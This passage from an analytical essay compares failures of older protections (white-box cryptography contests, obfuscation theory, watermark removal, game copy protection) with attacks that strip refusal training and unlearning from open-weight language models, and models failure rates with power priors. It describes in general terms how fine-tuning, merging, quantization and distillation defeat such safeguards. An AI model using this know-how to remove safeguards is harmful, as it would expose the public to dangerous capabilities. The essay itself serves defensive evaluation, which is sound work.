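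Since 2017, the WhibOx contests have tested such programs in public. Designers post a program with a key inside, and attackers try to recover the key. Participants can stay anonymous and don't have to explain their designs or attacks.

| Contest | Task of the program | Entries | Broken | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 24 during the contest, 3 afterwards | at least 51 days |
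| 2021 | ECDSA digital signatures | 97 | 97 | 35 hours |

Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020) report the entries and breaks for the first two contests in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*. They broke the three entries that survived the 2019 contest themselves. The 2021 figures come from Barbu and colleagues.

According to the WhibOx contest's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), an entry that survived $n$ days earned $n(n+1)/2$ points, and the winner had 406. That score corresponds to 28 days, although the organizers' slides from the WhibOx contest (2019) give 29. The runner-up's 78 points correspond to 12 days. About 86 percent of the entries lasted less than a day.

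Alpírez Bock and Treff report in *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge* that the three best entries in the 2019 contest remained unbroken for 51, 50 and 30 days. Those periods may end when the contest closed, in which case the programs remained unbroken for longer.

The 2024 WhibOx contest returned to digital signatures. An attacker who breaks an entry receives the points that entry has earned, and the scores of the two best attacking teams match those of the two best designs to two decimal places. The designs came from the security company IDEMIA and a team centered on Germany's federal office for information security, so these two teams evidently broke each other's work.

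The 2017 contest was a less harsh test than its count of 94 broken entries out of 94 suggests. When Alpírez Bock and Treff attacked the entries again, they found that 37 were plain AES programs with no white-box protection. Another 13 used scrambled tables or ordinary code obfuscation. One automated attack, which records the values a program handles and searches them for statistical traces of the key, broke all 50 of these. Leaving out the 37 unprotected programs gives a fairer count of 57 failures in 57.

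An attacker can use that automated attack without understanding the design. In 2021, a single automated check for repeated random numbers was also enough to break 60 percent of the entries, and the WhibOx contest (2021) lists one team with 92 breaks. Fine-tuning has the same advantage, because someone who trains a model on harmful answers doesn't have to know where in the weights the refusals lie or how the developer put them there.

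Published designs have done no better than contest entries. Goubin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that attackers had broken every public white-box design and that no provably secure one existed. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) calls the field an arms race in which many proposals are broken shortly after publication. Companies use white-box programs anyway, often with secret designs, because secure hardware is expensive and not always available. Alpírez Bock and Treff point out that a few days of protection can be enough if the company then replaces the program with one of a different design. A developer can't replace model weights this way after releasing them.

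The comparison with language models is weaker when it comes to the attacker's goal. An attacker who extracts an AES key can use it in any standard program and no longer needs the protected one, whereas an attacker who removes a model's refusals still needs the model to work.

### What the impossibility proof rules out

White-box designs fail in practice, and a theorem might show whether failure is unavoidable. The general version of the problem is software obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but its code is unintelligible. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can do this for every program, under what was then the natural definition of "unintelligible".

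That definition is called virtual black-box security. It requires that the rewritten code give away nothing beyond what one could learn by running the program. Let $O(C)$ be the obfuscated form of a program $C$. For every efficient attacker $A$ who reads the code, there must be an efficient simulator $S$ that can only run $C$ on inputs of its choice and yet does almost as well:

$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(C))=1]-\Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|})=1]\Big| \le \alpha(|C|).$$

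The simulator also receives the program's size, $|C|$. The error $\alpha$ shrinks extremely fast as that size grows. The output 1 can stand for any yes-or-no conclusion about the program.

The proof starts from a pair of programs. A "lock" returns a secret string $b$ when given the secret string $a$, and zero for any other input. A "tester" takes a program as input, runs it on $a$, and returns 1 if the result is $b$. Someone who has the code of both can feed the lock to the tester and get a 1, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them. If the lock is replaced with a program that always returns zero, the same test gives a 0. Someone who can only submit inputs to the programs can't tell the two cases apart without guessing $a$ or $b$, which is hopeless if the strings are long. The code therefore reveals a fact that submitting inputs does not. Further steps combine the pair into a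 single program.

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their example is contrived, and they leave open whether some useful programs can be obfuscated. But they show, under widely believed assumptions, that the problem persists for threshold circuits of fixed depth, which are built from units much like simple artificial neurons. So a model isn't exempt from the theorem just because it is a neural network. Still, the theorem shows only that some such networks can't be obfuscated, which gives no reason to think that a particular language model is one of them.

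Later researchers succeeded with a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to two programs $C_0$ and $C_1$ of the same size that give the same output for every input:

$$C_0(x)=C_1(x)\ \text{for all } x \quad\Rightarrow\quad i\mathcal{O}(C_0)\approx_c i\mathcal{O}(C_1).$$

The sign $\approx_c$ means that no efficient attacker can tell which of the two programs the obfuscated code came from. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result. In the contrived example, *every* program that computes the function reveals the secret fact, so the leak doesn't help an attacker tell two equivalent versions apart, and the weaker definition holds. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) proves that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all programs, stronger limits on black-box obfuscation follow.

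Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) note in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* that all earlier constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation needed assumptions invented for the purpose, and that other cryptographers broke several of them. Their own construction relies on four assumptions, all based on long-studied problems. This is a rare case in which a run of broken proposals ended with one that has much better foundations, although running it on programs of practical size has so far been infeasible.

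Even a practical version would protect language models less than it seems to. If a model refuses dangerous questions, and an equally large second model gives identical output for every prompt but contains no dangerous knowledge, then obfuscating the first would hide its knowledge, because nobody could tell it from an obfuscated version of the second. But a single jailbreak that draws out a dangerous answer would mean that no such second model exists, unless a model without the knowledge could somehow give the same answer. The guarantee therefore helps only a developer who has already solved jailbreaks. Like a model with SpecDef, an obfuscated model would also be hard to fine-tune for harmless purposes.

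### Watermarks in neural networks

The closest of the older records is that of watermarks in neural networks. A company that sells or shares a model may hide a watermark in it so that it can later prove that someone else's model is a copy. The watermark can be in the weights or in the model's answers to a secret set of inputs. The thief holds the model and wants to remove the watermark without making the model perform much worse.

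Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested eleven watermarking schemes whose inventors claimed that they were robust. The attacker's problem has nearly the same form as the weight holder's. If $m$ is the hidden message, $T$ the secret key for reading it and $E(T,M')$ the message read from the altered model $M'$, the attacker wants

$$\Delta\big(m, E(T,M')\big) < t \quad\text{and}\quad \text{accuracy}(M') \approx \text{accuracy}(M).$$

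Here $\Delta$ is the share of the message's bits that match, and $t$ is the threshold above which the owner can claim the model. The second condition concerns capability. Lukas and colleagues also recorded how long each attack took, since removing a mark is pointless if training a new model takes no longer.

None of the eleven schemes was robust, even though Lukas and colleagues counted a scheme as robust if its owner had at least one choice of settings that defeated all the attacks. No single attack from the literature removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did, and the resulting models kept high accuracy.

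The reasons for failure are also familiar. The inventors had each tested their scheme in isolation against a small set of attacks, and some schemes failed against methods that people already used to copy or compress models but had never tried as attacks on a watermark. Three of the eleven schemes came with a claim to resist any removal attack. For seven, the inventors didn't say whether the claim covered a thief who trains a new model on the old one's answers. One scheme, DAWN, changes answers as the owner's server sends them, so it protects only a model that the owner keeps. The fair count for an attacker who holds the weights is therefore closer to ten than eleven.

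The older image record and tamper resistance differ in both the kind of model and the kind of attack, and this record helps separate the two. Lukas and colleagues used image classifiers, and one of their data sets was CIFAR-10, which also dominates the older record. But their attackers could change the model and had to keep it accurate. All the defenses still failed. If having to keep the model accurate gave defenders a large advantage, at least a few would probably have survived.

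A watermark is easier to remove than a refusal in one respect, because it contributes nothing to the model's ordinary work and removing it need not damage anything. A self-destruction defense, by contrast, is designed so that harmful training also damages general ability. But a thief doesn't know the watermark's secret key and can't check whether the mark is gone, which makes removal harder, while someone who removes refusals can check by asking the model a dangerous question. Training a copy from a model's answers is also far cheaper for image classifiers, which are small, than for a leading language model.

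### What a delay is worth to a game publisher

Copy protection for games is the only record here in which researchers have estimated the monetary value of delaying an attack. Many publishers add Denuvo, a commercial protection program, to their PC games to stop people from running copies they haven't paid for. The attacker has the whole game, and everyone can use one successful crack, just as everyone can use one altered copy of a model.

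William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game cracked in its first week earns about 20 percent less in total than it would have earned uncracked. A crack after six weeks costs about 5 percent, and one after twelve weeks costs almost nothing. For a game that would have earned $10 million uncracked, delaying the crack from the first week to the sixth is worth about $1.5 million.

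Volckmann had to separate the effect of a crack from that of a game's popularity, since crackers might target the biggest titles first. heise online's *Games* reports that the speed of a crack was unrelated to a game's price or user ratings. He therefore treated the timing as random, which is reasonable but not conclusive, because other differences between the games could matter. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes that he also had no sales figures and estimated them from the number of user reviews and players. Slashdot gives an average overall loss of 19 percent, while heise online gives a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent for the first twelve weeks.

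The likeness ends with the way value changes over time. Let $v(t)$ be what protection is worth in week $t$. A safeguard that holds for $T$ weeks is then worth

$$V(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} v(t).$$

For a game, $v(t)$ is high at launch and close to zero after twelve weeks, so a protection that always fails eventually can still give the publisher nearly everything it wanted. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo at that point with minimal losses. Help with a biological weapon is still dangerous after twelve weeks. For a dangerous capability, $v(t)$ falls only when something else changes, for example when another developer releases an equally capable model without the safeguard or governments have used the time to prepare. A delay of a few weeks is therefore worth much less to a model developer than to a game publisher, and the safeguards tested so far have delayed attackers by far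 less than that.

### Whether the secret has to be inside

These records suggest that holding the protected object gives an attacker a great advantage, but they are a selection of cases in which protection tends to fail. Someone who steals an encrypted hard drive also holds the protected object, yet can work on it in private for years without decrypting any of it if the encryption is good and the key is stored elsewhere. A white-box program has to contain its key because it uses the key every time it runs, and a protected game likewise has to contain everything needed to play it.

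It therefore matters more whether the protected object contains what the attacker wants. A model with refusal training still does, and models put through the unlearning methods tested so far mostly do too. A language model should in principle be easier to protect than a white-box decryption program, because a developer could remove its knowledge of how to make a nerve agent and leave its ability to translate a letter intact, whereas the program can't decrypt without its key. In practice, dangerous and ordinary knowledge overlap, as TAR showed when it damaged the model's knowledge of harmless biology.

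Data filtering comes closer to the stolen hard drive, because it keeps the knowledge out of the model. But it protects less than leaving out a key does, because an attacker can often use public documents to teach the model the missing capability. For the filtered biology models, this costs perhaps $50 of computing. An AES key of the kind used in the first two contests can't be found in public documents, and its 128 bits allow about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, so leaving it out of an object protects the object almost perfectly.

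A key submitted to a white-box cryptography contest is also either right or wrong. The contest server can check it instantly, and a wrong key decrypts nothing. An attack on a language model can partly succeed because capabilities come in degrees, so two evaluators can disagree about whether a safeguard has failed. Failure rates in white-box cryptography are therefore less ambiguous than those for language models, but they include no counterpart to a safeguard that leaves the attacker with a somewhat less useful model.

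| Case | Attacker gains by altering the object | Object must still work afterwards | Object contains what the attacker wants | Attacker can get it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | no | no | no secret involved | does not apply |
| White-box keys | yes | no, the key is enough | yes | no |
| Watermarked networks | yes | yes | yes | by training a model |
| Protected games | yes | yes | yes | by paying |
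| Model with suppressed knowledge | yes | usually | yes | often |
| Model with filtered data | yes | usually | mostly no | often |

Watermark removal is the closest match in form to attacks on refusals and unlearning, since the attacker changes a network's weights and has to keep it accurate. White-box cryptography has a larger and better-documented record, and it is the closest match for the difficulty of hiding something that the object still contains. It also provides the clearest evidence that skilled designers can fail repeatedly even when they know exactly what the attacker can do. Copy protection is a poor guide to how long a safeguard in weights will last, but it does show that a breakable safeguard can be worthwhile when most of the harm comes early.

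None of these classes fits data filtering well. Their attackers succeed by finding or removing something in the object, so the classes' failure rates are weak evidence of how hard it is to add something.

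## How much the input record should count: a worked calculation and the arguments

A forecaster can give partial weight to an old record that is only partly relevant. Medical researchers often have such records from earlier studies. Suppose that 4 of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a tumor, while none of 50 unexposed animals do. A standard test can't rule out chance. But if that tumor hardly ever appeared in many earlier studies of unexposed animals, the chemical looks much more suspicious. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) uses this example to explain why researchers borrow from past studies, and proposes a way to control how much they borrow.

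### Counting old cases at a discount

Their method, the power prior, gives the old record a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Let $r$ be the unknown share of defenses that fail. The four batches of input defenses contained 44 defenses, of which 42 failed. If the cases are independent, the probability of that result is proportional to $r^{42}(1-r)^2$. Ibrahim and Chen raise this expression to the power $w$:

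$$\big(r^{42}(1-r)^{2}\big)^{w} = r^{42w}(1-r)^{2w}.$$

Each old case then counts as a fraction $w$ of a direct test, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (equal weight). At $w = 0.1$, all 44 old cases together count as much as 4.4 direct tests.

For the direct record, take the two defenses that Qi and colleagues tested, RepNoise and TAR, and the six that Zloczower and colleagues tested, and count all eight as failures. The calculation also needs a starting point. A common choice is to treat every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, as *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* does for medical trials that recruit too few children. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary survival. With $k$ failures in $n$ direct tests, the expected failure rate is

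$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1 + 42w + k}{2 + 44w + n}.$$

This follows from the general rule for yes-or-no outcomes, which *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets out for clinical trials.

| Weight $w$ | Expected failure rate, input record alone | Expected failure rate with eight direct failures | Chance that the true rate is below 80%, with eight direct failures |
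|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 92% | 7% |
| 1 | 93% | 94% | under 0.1% |

The expected failure rate depends heavily on the weight given to the input record when there are no direct tests, but with eight direct failures it stays between 90 and 94 percent at any weight. Two people who disagree completely about the relevance of old image defenses can therefore make nearly the same forecast for a new safeguard that resembles RepNoise or Vaccine.

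They would differ more in their confidence. Someone who ignores the input record would still see a 13 percent chance that more than a fifth of such safeguards hold, while someone who counts the record in full would almost rule that out.

The choice of weight largely determines the forecast for a new kind of safeguard that has barely been tested. Suppose a new safeguard is so unlike the others that the eight direct failures don't apply, and outside researchers attack it once without success. The expected failure rate for safeguards of this kind is then 33 percent at $w = 0$, 70 percent at $w = 0.1$ and 91 percent at $w = 1$. Data filtering is in roughly this position, since outsiders have tested it only a few times and it resembles neither record closely.

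### Where the weight comes from

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, connect the two methods and regard hierarchical models as the "gold standard" for combining studies. A hierarchical model gives each field its own failure rate but assumes the rates vary around a common average. The less they vary, the more we can learn about one field from another, so a large $w$ amounts to a belief that defenses of different kinds fail at similar rates.

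Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, puts a number on this. He derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average when the old and new rates differ by a known amount. For a single unknown rate and $N_0$ old cases, it is

$$w^* = \frac{1}{1 + 2N_0 D}, \qquad D = r_0 \ln\frac{r_0}{r} + (1-r_0)\ln\frac{1-r_0}{1-r},$$

where $r_0$ is the old failure rate and $r$ the new one. The divergence $D$ is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The next table applies the formula to 44 old cases with a failure rate of 95 percent.

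| True failure rate of tamper-resistant safeguards | Best weight | The 44 old cases are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 44 direct tests |
| 90% | 0.40 | 18 direct tests |
| 80% | 0.11 | 5 direct tests |
| 50% | 0.02 | 1 direct test |

A larger input record would hardly help. If the new rate is 80 percent, even a million broken image defenses would count for only about as much as five direct tests, because the remaining error comes from the difference between the fields.

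Reznik's formula is an approximation for large samples, and it requires the failure rate that the forecaster wants to find. It is still useful for checking whether a forecaster's views are consistent. A forecaster who gives the input record a weight of 0.4 should be prepared to say that tamper-resistant safeguards fail almost as often as image defenses did.

Under the formula, using twice the best weight lowers the probability that a forecaster gives to a long run of actual outcomes by only about 14 percent, but using full weight when the true rates are 95 and 80 percent makes that probability about 20 times too low. Reznik warns that giving full weight to a large, mismatched record can be far worse than having no record.

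The weight can be estimated from the data. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) shows that, for yes-or-no data under the usual assumptions, conflict between the records can drive the estimated weight toward 0 as they grow, but agreement can't drive it to 1. Eight failures in eight agree well with 42 in 44, but that agreement can't establish that the old record should count in full.

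The weight is therefore still partly a judgment, and Ibrahim and Chen advise researchers to try several, both small and large. In their example, they used an AIDS trial of AZT with 823 patients as the old record for a trial of the same drug in 183 patients with hereditary clotting disorders. When the larger trial had an average weight of 0.02, the results were compatible with AZT helping, harming or doing nothing. At an average weight of 0.53, the estimated range just excluded zero, in AZT's favor.

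They also allow a separate weight for each past study, which suits the input record because its parts differ so much. A forecaster might give the three classifier batches a weight of 0.05 and the twelve language-model defenses a weight of 0.3. The expected failure rate is then 85 percent before any direct tests. Adding ten failed watermarking schemes at a weight of 0.3 raises it to 89 percent. These weights are only illustrations, but even with fairly heavy discounting, the forecast remains pessimistic when nearly all the old cases failed.

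### Related cases and missing ones

The calculation treats the eight direct tests as independent, which they probably aren't. Six of the eight defenses share two of the four templates that Zloczower and colleagues identified. If defenses with the same template always failed together, there would be only four independent failures. The expected rate would then be 83 percent at $w = 0$, 88 percent at $w = 0.1$ and 94 percent at $w = 1$, so the choice of weight would matter more than it does with eight independent tests.

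Treating the cases as completely dependent goes too far, since VAA did much better on Zephyr than other defenses that share its template. But some dependence is likely in both records. Qi and colleagues argue that anyone who averages over many versions of one attack should account for the clustering, and the same reasoning applies to seven image defenses that all relied on masked gradients. Forty-four related cases contain less information than 44 independent ones, which is another reason to keep $w$ low.

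Counting VAA as a survivor because it held on Zephyr would lower the expected rate without any borrowing from 90 to 80 percent, a bigger change than any choice of $w$ produced with eight direct failures. That would be generous, because Zephyr was the only one of four models on which VAA held, and VAA made it much less capable. But with so short a record, the result depends on individual judgments like this one.

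Cases that never reached publication are harder to correct for. Suppose that researchers publish every successful attack but only a share $s$ of their failed ones. The share of successes in the literature is then

$$\frac{r}{r + s(1-r)}.$$

If 60 percent of defenses can be broken, and researchers publish every successful attack but only one failed attack in ten, the literature will show a failure rate of 94 percent. The retrospective studies of input defenses largely avoid this problem because they report results for every defense in the batch they tested.

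The direct tests are also partly protected from selection bias. Zloczower and colleagues chose their six defenses to cover different designs, which doesn't favor weak ones. Qi and colleagues chose two with clearly stated threat models, which may even favor defenses with careful inventors. But nobody knows how many other researchers have attacked a tamper-resistant model, failed and not published the result.

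### Reasons to expect at least as many failures

When both kinds of attacker want the same harmful answer, the containment argument is a sound reason to expect at least as many failures, and it does not depend on $w$. Successful prompt attacks then set a lower bound on the failure rate, and the fact that the attacks look different is no reason to discount it. Among the 44 cases, however, only Circuit Breakers clearly provides such a bound, because it is trained into a language model to stop the model's own user.

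Casper and colleagues point out that tests of tamper resistance have mostly used fine-tuning. They list other ways to weaken a model's safety, including merging the model with another, storing its weights at lower precision and distilling it into a new model. They say that researchers haven't yet studied these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant training. This gap doesn't change the eight existing failures, but it means that a future safeguard that withstands fine-tuning will have passed only part of the necessary test.

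The lack of patches makes little difference to the comparison at any one moment, since the old defenses mostly went unpatched too, but it matters more over time. If each safeguard had a 20 percent chance of being broken in each year of circulation, 67 percent would be broken within five years, and a study covering only the first year would miss most of those failures.

Most of the defenses in the input record fell to the first serious attack on them, while adversarial training has kept much of its robustness for years, so the record doesn't suggest that defenses decay at a steady rate. A sound safeguard in weights might also last, at least until computing prices fell enough to make an old attack affordable.

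The most direct link between the two fields is that researchers have repeated the same testing errors. Qi and colleagues write that after a decade of research, image defenses from leading conferences can still be broken by slight changes in the attack, and they cite a 2024 case in which correcting one line of code was enough. They hope that research on open-weight safeguards "will not suffer the same fate", and they ask for adaptive attacks, repeated runs and clearly limited claims. Zloczower and colleagues also draw a lesson about testing from the record of image defenses, but neither group uses the failure rate of those defenses to forecast the failure rate of open-weight safeguards.

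Researchers can learn to test better, but better testing may not produce better defenses. By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed an image defense was trying adaptive attacks, yet failures were no less common in the later batches.

### Reasons to give the old record less weight

Under the capability condition, some of the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues may not count as successes. On Qwen3, for example, the model defended with VAA lost capability at every learning rate as it became more harmful. But an attacker needs only one successful run, so the doubtful runs don't show that a defense held. A developer would need every reasonable attack to cause this loss of capability, and for most of the defenses, some attacks didn't.

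The case for discounting the input record is stronger when a defense withholds knowledge from the model by filtering its training data. The record has no counterpart to filtering, so its weight there should be close to zero. Removing it only returns the forecast to its starting point, which is 50 percent in this calculation and reflects ignorance rather than grounds for optimism. Confidence in filtering has to come from tests of filtered models, and their results differ on how much work an attacker needs to do.

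The starting point is also open to dispute. An optimist might begin as though one such safeguard had failed and three had held, which gives an expected failure rate of 25 percent. For safeguards like the eight tested, the eight direct failures would raise that to 75 percent, even without counting the input record. Starting optimistically therefore makes a noticeable difference, but not enough to make success likely for familiar designs.

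The field is also young. Twelve of the fifteen defenses that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed appeared in 2025 or later. In the TAR paper, Mazeika and his coauthors say some people considered tamper resistance intractable, and present their results as proof that progress is possible. They expect later work to fix TAR's uneven protection easily, and report that they could patch particular weaknesses by targeting them.

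Casper and colleagues also see room for better methods. Developers could train against tampering for longer, start during the model's initial training, or simulate a wider range of attacks. They might also learn what successful unlearning should look like inside a network by studying models that never learned the subject. But Casper and colleagues concede that later training may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

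Early failures are weak evidence about what a mature field could achieve, so this argument has some force for forecasts many years ahead, but less for the next few safeguards. Patching known weaknesses resembles training an image classifier against a fixed set of attacks, a defense that tended to fail as soon as someone tried a new attack. The attackers are also beginners with a lot left to learn, and Zloczower and colleagues didn't even tailor their attack to the defenses.

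### What the developer promises

So far "failure" has had a single meaning, but developers can make very different promises about the same safeguard. Let $C$ be the cost of the cheapest attack that produces a harmful and capable model. A developer who says that no determined attacker will succeed is claiming that $C$ exceeds anything an attacker could spend. A developer who says that success will cost more than a stated sum $B$ is claiming only that $C > B$. A larger sum is harder to promise:

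$$\Pr[C > B_2] \le \Pr[C > B_1] \quad \text{whenever } B_2 > B_1 .$$

The input record is barely needed to judge the promise that no determined attacker will succeed. If enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, as Casper and colleagues hold, the promise is false regardless of what happened to image defenses or the value of $w$.

The input record is relevant to a promise about cost, but it deserves the least weight there, because the researchers who compiled it took almost no account of what an attack cost. The choice of weight also matters more for such a promise. Suppose an evaluator decides that three of the eight directly tested defenses raised the attacker's costs above the stated sum, which leaves five failures. The expected failure rate is then 60 percent at $w = 0$, 71 percent at $w = 0.1$ and 89 percent at $w = 1$. That is a range of 29 points, compared with 4 when all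 eight had failed.

The old record is better used to correct a developer's figures. Inventors of image defenses usually overstated their robustness, and outside tests of RepNoise and TAR found the same problem. If a developer says removing a safeguard costs $10,000, a cautious buyer might plan for $1,000 until outsiders have tested the safeguard. The right size of the correction is uncertain, but lowering the figure is more sensible than assuming the safeguard adds no cost. Any estimate should include skilled work as well as computing, and it will probably fall as AI agents do more of the engineering.

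Much of the apparent disagreement among researchers comes from these different promises. Mazeika and his coauthors claim resistance only to an attacker with a limited budget. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly delay an attack and shouldn't yet count as durable protection, which is compatible with that claim. Qi and colleagues, who broke TAR mostly within its stated limits, disagree with the TAR paper more directly. They also note that a defense can make attacks harder on average without improving the worst case.

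Qi and colleagues also separate deliberate attacks from accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records may weaken the safeguards without meaning to, and they consider protection against this useful even if a determined attacker can get past it. A developer who promises only that ordinary fine-tuning won't remove a safeguard claims much less. The 42 broken input defenses and the eight direct failures provide little evidence about that narrower claim, because in nearly all those tests someone was trying to break the defense. The relevant evidence is how well safeguards survive harmless fine-tuning, which a developer can measure before release.
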